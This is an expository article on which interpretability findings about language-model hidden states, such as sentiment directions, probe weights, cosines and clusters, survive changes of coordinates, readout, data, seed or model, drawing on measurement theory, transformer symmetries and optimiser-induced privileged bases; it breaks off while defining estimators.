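# Which interpretability claims survive a change of basis or readout choice

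## Absolute and relational claims about a network's internal states

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model such as GPT-2 turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through a series of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next word. The lists are unlabeled, so researchers search them for structure and report findings such as "positive and negative sentiment lie along one direction" or "these two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8". Most such findings depend on choices that another researcher could have made differently, and some depend on accidents of training, such as the axes in which the network's numbers ended up. A finding that changes with those choices or accidents may describe them more than it describes the network.

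### Hidden states and a sentiment direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and holds one vector for every token at every layer. That vector is a hidden state, or activation. In GPT-2 small it has 768 entries, so each hidden state is a point in a space with 768 axes, and the set of axes is the basis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of a layer as an addition:

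new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward part transforms each position separately. Because both parts only add to each token's vector, the hidden state at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running total is called the residual stream.

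Sentiment is a convenient running example. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave short movie reviews to GPT-2 small. The positive reviews had the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the negative versions used words like "horrible" and "hated". They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and looked for a direction that separates positive reviews from negative ones.

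The simplest method subtracts the mean hidden state over the negative reviews from the mean over the positive ones, which gives a difference-of-means direction. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes w·h + b for a hidden state h and converts the result into a probability of "positive". Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the predictions match the labels. Because w has as many entries as the hidden state, researchers often treat it as a direction too.

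A researcher can use a direction v to measure or to intervene. The dot product v·h gives each token a sentiment score. The researcher can also use v as a steering vector by adding a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. Tigges and colleagues did this while GPT-2 small was completing an enthusiastic review, and larger negative multiples gave more negative completions.

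All of this presupposes that somebody already has sentiment in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a named property. It is a second network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a dictionary of directions, usually several times more directions than the hidden state has entries, while using only a few of them at a time. In its standard form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state, z lists how strongly each dictionary direction is active, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of those activities, and λ sets the price of using many directions. A researcher then reads the texts on which a given direction is active and gives it a name. If one is active mostly on words of praise, it becomes a candidate sentiment feature.

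### The choices behind a reported finding

"GPT-2 small has a sentiment direction" is shorthand for a result that depends on the choice of model and on how the direction was measured. The published model comes from one training run, with one seed fixing its random starting weights. Researchers then choose a layer, a token position, example texts, an estimator (the procedure that computes the direction) and, for a comparison, a similarity measure. The readout consists of the layer, the token position, the estimator and any similarity measure.

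Tigges and colleagues report most of the choices in this chain, so it is easy to see where they could have chosen differently. They drew their adjectives from a pool of 85. They used five estimators: difference of means, a logistic-regression probe, k-means, principal component analysis (PCA) and distributed alignment search (DAS). K-means splits the hidden states into two clusters and takes the direction between their centres. PCA takes the direction of greatest variation. DAS searches for the direction along which swapping the hidden state's component between a positive and a negative review has the largest effect on the predicted word.

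The token position was a choice too, since the same study found that the model also gathers sentiment at tokens with no emotional content of their own, such as commas and the word "movie". The choice of layer can reverse the sign of the score. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" scores negative in the first couple of layers and positive a few layers later, once the negation has taken effect. Two researchers who use the same direction at different layers can therefore disagree about the sentiment of "doubt" without either being wrong.

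Researchers sometimes choose a readout by searching over many candidates. According to Barez and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues did this when studying why chat models refuse requests. They tried many layers and token positions and kept the vector that steered refusal best.

### Two sorts of claim

An absolute claim names a specific direction or a specific number. For example, a claim can specify the sentiment direction in GPT-2 small as 768 numbers, which anyone could add to the model's residual stream. A claim can also give the cosine between two directions. The cosine of vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine is 0.99 between the probe and difference-of-means directions and 0.73 between the K-means and DAS directions. A claim that counts dimensions is absolute too. *Representation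 Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) studies a procedure that counts the components that a passage's hidden states occupy.

Relational claims concern order, grouping or the pattern of similarities among several items. Tigges and colleagues made a claim about order when they had GPT-4 label tokens from across the range of sentiment scores and found that negative words dominated one end, positive words the other, and neutral words the middle. Their finding that directions from the middle layers transfer best from the toy reviews to real ones is also about order. A claim that an emotion model's "joy" and "delight" fall into one cluster and "grief" into another would be about grouping. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare whole patterns, using how similar a network's hidden states are for each pair of inputs.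 Karasan points out that both methods compare relations between examples rather than individual coordinates.

The distinction between absolute and relational claims is imperfect because a cosine is already a relation between two vectors. "The cosine is 0.99" counts as absolute here because it states a value. "The probe direction lies closer to the difference of means than to the K-means direction" counts as relational, though it rests on two cosines, 0.99 and 0.79. Anything that distorts angles can make either claim false. The relational claim can withstand more distortion, since both cosines can change a good deal before their order flips, but if they were 0.80 and 0.79, a small change could flip it.

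*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a finer classification, grouping common quantities by the largest family of coordinate changes that leaves each one intact. Cosine similarity, which compares two directions, falls in the same class as linear CKA, which compares two whole representations. The length of a vector survives fewer changes than either, and the number of independent dimensions that a set of hidden states spans, if counted exactly, survives more. Whether a claim is absolute or relational is therefore only a first guess at how well it survives coordinate changes, and each claim needs to be checked individually.

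For that check, Yao and colleagues want four things stated: the object (say, a direction), the procedure that produces it, the property asserted of it, and the changes the claim is supposed to survive. Papers usually give the first three but often omit the fourth, and without it nobody can tell whether a new result contradicts the old one.

### A test from measurement theory

Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models existed. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether human sensation is measurable. Its 19 members debated for seven years without agreeing. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that they were really disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement". Numbers can be assigned to things under different rules, and the rule determines how freely the numbers can be changed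 without losing information.

| Scale | Permitted change | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Numbers on football shirts | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Order |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Ratios of differences |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, weight | Ratios |

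Whatever survives on one scale also survives on the scales below it. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, define a statement about numbers as meaningful when no permitted change of scale can change whether it is true. A meaningful statement can still be false. If "Yesterday was warmer than today" is false, it is false on every thermometer.

Temperature shows the definition at work. At 20°C it seems natural to say that the air is twice as warm as at 10°C. Converting to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, which gives 68°F and 50°F, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The weather has not changed, so "twice as warm" was a fact about where Celsius puts its zero. Differences do better. Going from 10°C to 20°C is twice the rise of going from 10°C to 15°C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees, again a factor of two. The reason is short. If every reading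 x becomes ax + b, then

[(ax₁ + b) − (ax₂ + b)] / [(ax₃ + b) − (ax₄ + b)] = (x₁ − x₂) / (x₃ − x₄)

because each b cancels within its own difference and a cancels between top and bottom. Order survives as well, so long as a is positive.

Whether a claim is meaningful on a given scale depends on the whole statement, not just on the operations it uses. Suppes and Zinnes show that "the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third" is meaningless. Readings of 1, 2 and 2 satisfy it, but moving the zero so that every reading drops by one gives 0, 1 and 1, which do not. Yet "January's average maximum was higher than February's" is meaningful, even though computing an average also involves adding temperatures. Likewise, whether one may use cosines depends on what the finished claim says.

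A sentiment score, like a temperature, has an arbitrary unit and zero point. Doubling the length of v doubles every score, and measuring from the average hidden state instead of from the origin shifts every score by the same amount. If "superb" scores 4 and "nice" scores 2, it doesn't follow that "superb" is twice as positive. Even the sign of a score depends on the zero point, so it matters that Tigges and colleagues measured from the mean when they counted how often negation flips a word's sentiment. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) goes further and treats concept scores as ordinal. On that view, a size score of 1.3 for a single object means nothing by itself, but a change to the object should move the model's score in the same direction as a person's judgement.

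Suppes and Zinnes, who invented the test, note in a footnote that passing it may be necessary but not sufficient, because a field can have further requirements. In classical mechanics, for instance, one might also require that a statement hold for an observer moving at constant speed. Interpretability has further requirements too, and most of them are much harder to write down than a change of units.

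### Five changes

A change of coordinates is the closest match to the thermometer case. Rotating every hidden state and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate changes the stored numbers but leaves the network's output the same for every input. Networks vary in which rotations they allow, but such rotations are used in practice. Karasan notes that QuaRot, a method for compressing language models, builds them into the models' residual streams. Since the function is exactly the same before and after, any claim that is true in one set of coordinates and false in the other is a claim about the axes. Algebra can show whether a claim holds for a whole family of rotations at once.

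The other four changes, to the readout, the data sample, the seed and the model, are more than relabellings because each can alter what is being measured. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, distinguishes changing how a quantity is measured from changing which quantity is measured. Another instrument, training run or data sample may be a legitimate alternative way to measure the same quantity. Moving from air temperature to surface temperature changes the quantity, so a different reading is not a failure. As a cautionary case, Žliobaitė describes two thermometers with learned calibration that both pass the usual accuracy checks but disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. Physicists would treat that disagreement as a failure of measurement rather than as noise.

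A change of readout can change either the instrument or the quantity being measured. Replacing a difference of means with a probe seems to change only the instrument. Reading "doubt" at a later layer seems more like changing the quantity, since the early score reflects the word and the late score reflects the word in its sentence. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question, from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it from data. A probe's accuracy shows whether sentiment can be decoded from the hidden states, while a steering experiment shows how altering those states affects the output. These are different estimands, so a direction can do well on one and badly on the other without contradiction.

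Testing on fresh data means replacing the examples, say with 60 other adjectives, while keeping the model and the procedure fixed. If the new adjectives come from the same pool, any change in the direction is sampling error. If they come from restaurant reviews, the direction may change because "sentiment" now covers something else.

A new seed means training the network again from different random weights. Yao and colleagues accept the objection that nobody uses the retrained network, and that the geometry of the network people do use is a fact in its own right. They add that anyone who attributes this geometry to more than one run has to show that it is stable across seeds and training runs. Algebra cannot show this, because two runs generally do not compute exactly the same function.

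Some claims cannot be stated across models whose hidden states differ in size. Pythia-1.4b, another model in the sentiment study, has hidden states with 2,048 entries, while those of GPT-2 small have 768. The cosine between their sentiment directions is undefined unless someone builds a map between the two spaces, and the result then depends on the map. Order, grouping and similarity tables need no map, because each can be computed within each model on the same inputs and then compared.

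Any claim survives if the list of permitted changes is short enough, so Yao and colleagues measure a claim's strength by the largest family of changes it survives. Their families contain only coordinate changes, and one such family can contain another. The other four changes do not nest this way. For example, a direction may stay the same on new data but disappear under a new seed, while an ordering of layers may change on new data but stay the same under a new seed.

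## What changes and what stays fixed when the coordinates change

We can use algebra to determine which claims survive a change of coordinates. Suppose one part of a network computes h = Ux from its input x, and the next part computes y = Vh. For any invertible matrix A, replacing U with AU and V with VA⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because VA⁻¹AUx = VUx. But the vector between the two parts is now Ah instead of h, so its entries are different, and lengths and angles may be different too.

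Real networks have other operations between their matrices, and each of these narrows the choice of A.

### Which maps are possible where

Neurons allow the fewest changes of basis. The feed-forward part of a transformer layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on one entry at a time. The entries of σ(W₁x) are the layer's neurons. Because σ treats all entries alike, permuting the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way reorders the neurons without changing the layer's output. Rotating the entries generally does change the output. For example, ReLU, a common choice of σ that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

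Before a layer reads the residual stream, many language models apply RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by its length (up to a constant) and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that one can rotate the whole stream in these models by any orthogonal matrix Q without changing the outputs. Because the gains scale each axis separately, they must first be absorbed into the next weight matrix. Then every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by Q, and every matrix that reads from it is multiplied by Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation.

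We can prove this by following one hidden state through a layer. The stream now holds Qh instead of h. Since Q preserves length, RMSNorm(Qh) = Q·RMSNorm(h). The reading matrix W₁Qᵀ cancels the rotation, so the neurons take the same values as before. The writing matrix QW₂ rotates the layer's output o, and adding it to the stream gives Qh + Qo = Q(h + o). The same steps repeat in every layer until the final matrix cancels Q. If the map changed lengths, RMSNorm would divide each token's vector by a different wrong amount, and no fixed matrix could correct for that.

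The invariance also holds on real hardware, where numbers have limited precision. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a trained model with 200 million parameters. The rotations barely changed its test loss of about 3.02, and had much less effect than training with a different seed.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, an older normalisation than RMSNorm that also subtracts the mean of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction singles out one direction, the vector of all ones, so applying an arbitrary rotation before LayerNorm is not generally equivalent to applying it after. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the preceding weight matrices, which turns the network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

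Adding the same constant to every entry of every hidden state in GPT-2 small doesn't change the model's outputs, because each layer starts by subtracting the mean of the entries, which removes the constant. This could be done by adding the constant to the position embeddings. As the constant grows, all hidden states point closer to the direction of the all-ones vector, and the cosine between any two of them approaches 1. Differences of means don't change, because the constant cancels. Cosines can also differ depending on whether they are measured just before or just after the LayerNorm gains, even in the same model and on the same text, so cosines from different papers may not be comparable.

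An attention head turns one token's hidden state into a query vector and another's into a key vector, then uses only their dot product. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix therefore leaves the dot product unchanged, as long as the keys are multiplied by the matrix's inverse transpose. Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on token position, which limits the choice to matrices that commute with those rotations. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete list of the permitted transformations for standard transformers, including those that use these rotations.

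At the final readout, one matrix turns the last normalised hidden state into a score for each possible next word. We can apply any invertible map to that state without changing the scores, as long as we also multiply the matrix on the right by the map's inverse.

### What identical outputs imply about the last layer

These rewrites start from one network and produce another. The reverse problem is to take two networks with the same outputs and work out how their hidden states differ. Lee and Kondor (2026) solved it for the final readout in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*.

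Let γ(x) be the vector of d numbers that a model computes for input x just before its final matrix Λ, which has one row for each possible output. The scores are Λγ(x). A second model has its own γ* and Λ*, also with d-entry vectors. Lee and Kondor's Theorem 2.1 assumes that the vectors γ(x) span all d dimensions and that both matrices have rank d, so that no direction is idle. If the two models give the same scores for every input, then there is exactly one invertible matrix A such that

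γ*(x) = A⁻ᵀγ(x) and Λ* = ΛAᵀ

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A.

To prove this, let L be a square matrix made of d linearly independent rows of Λ, and let L* be made of the same rows of Λ*. Equal scores mean that L*γ*(x) = Lγ(x) for every input x. If some combination of the rows of L* were zero, the same combination of scores would be zero for every input. Since the vectors γ(x) span the space, that combination of the rows of L would also be zero, which contradicts their independence. So L* is invertible, and γ*(x) = (L*)⁻¹Lγ(x). This one fixed matrix, (L*)⁻¹L, converts every hidden state of the first model into the matching state of the second, even if the models differ in architecture, seed and everything else before the last layer.

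Two extensions bring the theorem closer to real language models. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount, so two models with the same probabilities can also differ by a vector c added to every row of the readout matrix. If the readout also has a bias for each output, the biases can offset a constant shift of the hidden states. The relation between hidden states then becomes affine (a linear map plus a constant vector), and h becomes A⁻ᵀh + b.

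Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, because no two separately trained models agree exactly. If the mean squared difference between the two models' scores is at most ε², some linear map predicts the second model's hidden states from the first's with a mean squared error of at most ε²/σ². Here σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's readout matrix, which is the least the scores can change per unit change in the hidden state. When σ is small, the guarantee is weak, because hidden states can differ a lot along a direction that hardly affects the scores.

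Without a linear readout, high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover the answer. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the linear readout. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. With other seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. Lee and Kondor likewise limit their exact result to the final readout and leave open which symmetries hold in the middle layers.

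### How directions and probes transform

Let A be the matrix that acts on the hidden states, so that h becomes Ah. The average of the new states is A times the old average, so a difference of means m becomes Am. A steering vector v also becomes Av, because A(h + αv) = Ah + αAv.

Probe weights follow a different one. The new weights w′ have to give the same score as before, so w′·Ah = w·h for every h. That requires Aᵀw′ = w, or

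w′ = A⁻ᵀw

and the score is then wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h. Gradients of the output with respect to the hidden state behave like probe weights. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, gives the simplest case: if one coordinate of the state grows by a factor of d, the matching entry of the gradient shrinks by the same factor. Shu concludes that one can't feed gradients into a method built for hidden states without first converting them, using the covariance of the data.

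For a rotation, A⁻ᵀ equals A and the two rules coincide, so it is easy to overlook that there are two. A shear separates them. Take

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

which sends (x, y) to (x + y, y), and suppose that two concepts originally lie along the two axes, whether a researcher finds them with mean differences or with probes.

| | First concept | Second concept | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates, either method | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
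| Mean differences after the shear | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | +0.71 |
| Probe weights after the shear | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | −0.71 |

The shear doesn't change the scores. The hidden state (2, 3) originally scores 2 on the first concept and 3 on the second. After the shear it is (5, 3), and the new probe weights give 5 − 3 = 2 for the first concept and 3 for the second. But one researcher would now report that the concepts are positively related, and another would report that they are opposed.

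Rankings of cosines can flip as well. If a third concept has the mean difference (1, 1) and we stretch the second axis by a factor s, its mean difference becomes (1, s), while the other two concepts stay on their axes. Its cosine is then 1/√(1 + s²) with the first axis and s/√(1 + s²) with the second. At s = 0.5 these are 0.89 and 0.45, so the third concept is closer to the first. At s = 2 the values swap, and it is closer to the second. Probe weights scale inversely, so (1, 1) becomes (1, 1/s), and at s = 2 mean differences and probe weights give opposite rankings in the same network.

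An invertible map can send any set of linearly independent vectors to any other linearly independent set of the same size. So for up to 768 linearly independent concept directions in GPT-2 small, we can choose coordinates that produce any pattern of cosines that independent vectors can have. If all invertible maps are allowed, a change of coordinates can therefore alter the ranking of cosines as well as their values. In the residual stream between layers, the architecture permits only rotations, so both stay fixed, apart from the complications with LayerNorm.

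### Cosines that use the covariance

A researcher can repair the cosine by measuring angles relative to the spread of the data. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how each pair of entries varies together. After the change of coordinates it becomes AΣAᵀ. For two mean differences m and n,

(Am)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(An) = mᵀΣ⁻¹n

because every A cancels. Replacing each dot product in the cosine formula with this expression gives a covariance-adjusted cosine:

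mᵀΣ⁻¹n / √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m · nᵀΣ⁻¹n)

In the shear example, suppose the two entries of the original states were uncorrelated with variance 1. The shear changes the covariance matrix to [[2, 1], [1, 1]], whose inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so the adjusted cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0 again.

For probe weights w and u, the invariant quantity is wᵀΣu, which uses the activation covariance Σ rather than its inverse. This is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the adjusted cosine between the probes is the correlation of their scores over the texts.

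The "causal inner product" of Park, Choe and Veitch serves a similar purpose at the final readout. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the transformation, which subtracts a constant vector from the vectors that represent output tokens, multiplies the results by an invertible matrix, and multiplies the hidden states by that matrix's inverse transpose. The output probabilities stay the same, and tokens and hidden states now share one space where the ordinary dot product applies to both.

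The adjustment amplifies noise in the directions where hidden states vary least, because Σ⁻¹ gives those directions the most weight. Suppose the variance is 1 along one axis and 0.01 along another. An error of 0.1 along the second axis adds 0.1²/0.01 = 1 to a vector's squared adjusted length, as much as a real component of 1 along the first.

Sampling error in the difference between two class means adds up across dimensions. If each class has n examples and within-class covariance Σ, the error has covariance 2Σ/n. After whitening with Σ, its expected squared length is 2d/n, where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 768 and n = 100, that is about 15.4. If the class means lie two standard deviations apart along the direction that best separates them, the true squared length is only 4, so most of the whitened vector would be noise.

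That calculation treats Σ as known, but in practice researchers have to estimate it. An estimate from 200 examples with 768 entries each has no inverse. Researchers can use far more text, or add a small constant λ to the diagonal of Σ to make the inverse stable. Adding λ makes the invariance inexact, because A(Σ + λI)Aᵀ equals AΣAᵀ + λI only if A is a rotation. The adjustment also makes the cosine depend on the text used to estimate Σ, so a value based on film reviews may not match one based on legal documents.

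### Probes that work in any coordinates

A probe that can use every entry of a hidden state has an equivalent in any other coordinates that gives the same scores, but a probe restricted to ten of the 768 entries may not, because computing the same score after a rotation can require all 768. Lee and Kondor therefore propose that a family of probes should be stable under affine maps, meaning that if f(h) belongs to the family, so should f(Ah + b) for every invertible A and every b.

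They add that the probes should be simple, so that a good result reflects the hidden states and not the probe's capacity to learn. They define a simple family as a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions, which means every member is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions. Their Theorem 2.3 shows that the only stable families of this kind, apart from the zero function alone, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes with an offset, and degree 2 adds squares and products of entries.

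Substituting Ah + b into a polynomial can't raise its degree, so the polynomials up to a given degree stay within that family when the coordinates change. The sine function suggests why other families built from a finite list of functions don't have this property. Shifting sin h gives a combination of sin h and cos h, so those two functions are enough to cover every shift. But stretching it gives sin 2h, sin 3h and so on, and no finite list covers them all.

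Lee and Kondor compared two probes on artificial 64-entry states, with a target that involved a product of two linear functions. One probe used all the quadratic terms and the other used only 50. They then applied 20 random affine maps to the states. Converting the full quadratic probe by algebra reproduced its scores to within about 10⁻¹¹. The probe that kept the same 50 terms fell to an R² of −18.3, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

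Polynomials are the unique answer partly because of how Lee and Kondor define simplicity. Neural-network probes with one hidden layer of fixed width are also stable under affine maps, since their first layer can absorb A and b. They fall outside the theorem because the sum of two such probes generally needs a wider layer. Even when a family of probes is stable, the probe selected by training can depend on the coordinates. Many researchers train linear probes with a penalty on ‖w‖², which changes under a shear, so the penalty can favour different probes in different coordinates.

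### Which claims survive which maps

| Claim | Permutation of axes | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Entry 138 is large on words of praise" | Survives, with a new entry number | Fails | Fails |
| A direction, as a list of numbers | Same numbers in a new order | Numbers change, by one rule for all vectors | Numbers change, by separate rules for mean differences and probe weights |
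| A cosine between directions | Survives | Survives | Fails, unless covariance-adjusted |
| A ranking of cosines | Survives | Survives | Fails, unless covariance-adjusted |
| K-means clusters | Survive | Survive | Fail |
| "A linear probe can decode sentiment" | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| "Few entries are non-zero" | Survives | Fails | Fails |

"Fails" means that some map of that kind makes a true claim false, not that every map does.

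The k-means row may be the most surprising, since a grouping seems more robust than a number. K-means minimises squared distances within clusters, so for four points at the corners of a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high, the best two clusters are the left pair and the right pair. Stretching the height to 4 changes the best clusters to the top pair and the bottom pair.

Even a rotation can make a sparse vector dense: turning (1, 0) by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71). A sparse autoencoder's code can stay sparse under rotation, because its dictionary can rotate with the hidden states while the same dictionary directions stay active. A shear, however, changes the size of the reconstruction errors that training minimises, so training in the new coordinates could produce a different dictionary.

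*Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, an online essay, considers what survives if all smooth, reversible changes of coordinates are allowed, including nonlinear ones. Near any given input, a layer behaves like a matrix, its Jacobian. Changing coordinates before and after the layer multiplies this matrix on both sides by invertible matrices, which can turn it into any matrix of the same size and rank. The only local property that survives is therefore the rank, the number of independent pieces of information that pass through the layer. Some global facts about shape also survive, such as whether the inputs that give a certain output form a loop or a line. But some coordinates make every layer sparse, so finding sparsity would not be evidence of anything. The essay suggests that these invariants will probably account for only part of what interpretability needs, and it looks for reasons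 to allow fewer coordinate changes.

### The same program in two sets of variables

Some transformations that researchers call a change of basis also discard information, and then even linear decodability can fail. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) gives an example using Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformers. Tracr labels the coordinates of the residual stream, so the correct description of the network is known in advance.

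Erramilli compiled programs that detect the letter A followed by B and ran them on all 243 possible inputs, which gave 1,215 positions to predict. The full set of compiler variables includes one that records whether the pattern has occurred, and a weighted sum of that set predicted the detector perfectly (R² = 1.0). When Erramilli kept only the variables available before the detection, such as "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", a weighted sum explained only about half of the variance. Adding products of pairs of variables brought R² back to 1.0, and the fit selected the right product, previous-A times current-B.

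The computation therefore looks additive in one description and like an interaction in the other. This is because, if a and b are each 0 or 1, their product is 1 only when both are 1, and no sum of separate contributions from a and b can reproduce that.

Erramilli also checked that the network uses the detector. Setting the detector coordinates to zero just before the output reduced the R² of the program's output from 1.00 to about −0.05 in one version of the program and −0.51 in another. Replacing the coordinates with a reconstruction from separate contributions raised R² to about 0.55 in both versions, and a reconstruction with products restored it fully.

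This is consistent with the table, because the smaller set of variables leaves out the detector coordinate, so no invertible map connects it with the full set. Under an invertible linear map, the detector would remain a weighted sum of the new coordinates. Lee and Kondor's experiments show the same stability for a similar target. They hid two variables a and b, each −1 or +1, in 64-entry states and tested whether probes could tell if a equals b. A linear probe scored 0.501, which is chance. A quadratic probe scored 1.000, and its score did not drop after affine changes of coordinates. The claim that a computation needs an interaction can therefore hold under every invertible linear map and still depend on which variables the researcher keeps.

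### The fixed checkpoint and its special axes

Lee and Kondor argue that rotated and sheared versions of a model matter even to someone studying a single checkpoint with one set of weights and one basis, because fixing the checkpoint doesn't make its coordinates part of the information it represents. If an invertible affine map g rewrites the states h as g(h), every probe f has a counterpart f∘g⁻¹ that gives each input the same score. If a restriction on probes allows f but excludes f∘g⁻¹, a property looks accessible in one version and inaccessible in the other, although both contain the same information.

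That is a good answer to claims about what a network represents, but it matters less to someone who wants to steer this particular checkpoint and needs only 768 numbers in the stored coordinates. It also leaves open which rewrites should count. In the middle of the residual stream, one could shear the hidden states and have each layer undo the shear before normalising. The outputs would be the same, but the network would contain extra matrices that no standard transformer has. Whether its hidden states are "the same representation" is a matter of definition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* therefore treats the idea that networks encode concepts as directions as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

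The objection is stronger where the network has a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture or training treats differently from other directions. Neurons are the clearest case because ReLU acts on each one separately. A claim about an individual neuron therefore survives every permutation of the neurons, even though it wouldn't survive a rotation.

The axes of the residual stream are special in trained models, although nothing in the architecture suggests they should be. Tim Dettmers discovered that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Following up on this, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of their own model. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which doesn't require choosing a threshold for outliers. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and larger when extreme values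 are common. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of a hidden state should follow a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same hidden states.

They then looked for the cause of the outliers. A model trained with a version of RMSNorm that treats all directions equally had outliers at least as extreme, which ruled out LayerNorm. The rotation experiments made rounding errors an unlikely cause. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, though they didn't claim to have proved it.

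The path of training with Adam depends on the axes in which the computer stores the weights, because Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, every weight with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by nearly the same amount. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), ordinary gradient descent moves them along the line through (3, 1), while Adam moves them along the line through (1, 1). If the engineer had stored the weights in rotated axes where the gradient was (3.16, 0), Adam would have moved them along the first axis, which is the original line through (3, 1).

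*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that training with Adam depends on the choice of basis inside attention heads. Singh trained two copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation of each head's queries and keys, so they initially computed the same function. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores were 56% apart. They did not diverge under gradient descent. Adam does train copies identically when they differ only in the order and signs of their coordinates, as its update rule implies.

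Caples and Neuhaus studied the outliers directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent plus momentum it stayed near 0, although that model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), modifying Adam to keep its statistics in a rotated basis almost eliminated the outliers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), weakening Adam's separate treatment of each weight also reduced them, in transformers with 130 million parameters.

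Adam benefits from the standard axes in some ways. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that it trains worse when a random rotation mixes all of a network's weights, and that the harm is smaller when the rotation stays within each layer. But the special axes of the residual stream seem to be a by-product. Elhage and colleagues trained one model in which every read from and write to the stream passed through a different fixed rotation. It performed as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of its residual stream was almost exactly 3. A published checkpoint can therefore have a residual-stream coordinate that is reliably extreme, even though a network without any such coordinate would perform equally well.

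## How the extraction method changes the direction

Mean differences and probe weights respond differently to a change of coordinates, but they usually differ even in the original coordinates. Two researchers using the same model, layer and labelled texts can report nearly perpendicular directions for one concept because one subtracted class averages and the other trained a classifier.

### Four estimators

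If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states over texts with and without a property, the difference of means is

m = μ₁ − μ₀

and it gives the displacement of the average state when the property is present. It ignores how widely the states spread around each average.

The linear discriminant, or covariance-corrected mean difference, takes the spread into account. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states within a class, averaged over the two classes, the discriminant direction is

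w = Σ⁻¹m

Its aim is separation: no other direction gives scores w·h with a larger ratio of between-class to within-class variance.

Logistic regression has no closed formula. Training searches for the weights w and offset b that minimise the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

plus a penalty (α/2)‖w‖². Here y is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the others, and p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is the predicted probability. The aim is accurate predictions.

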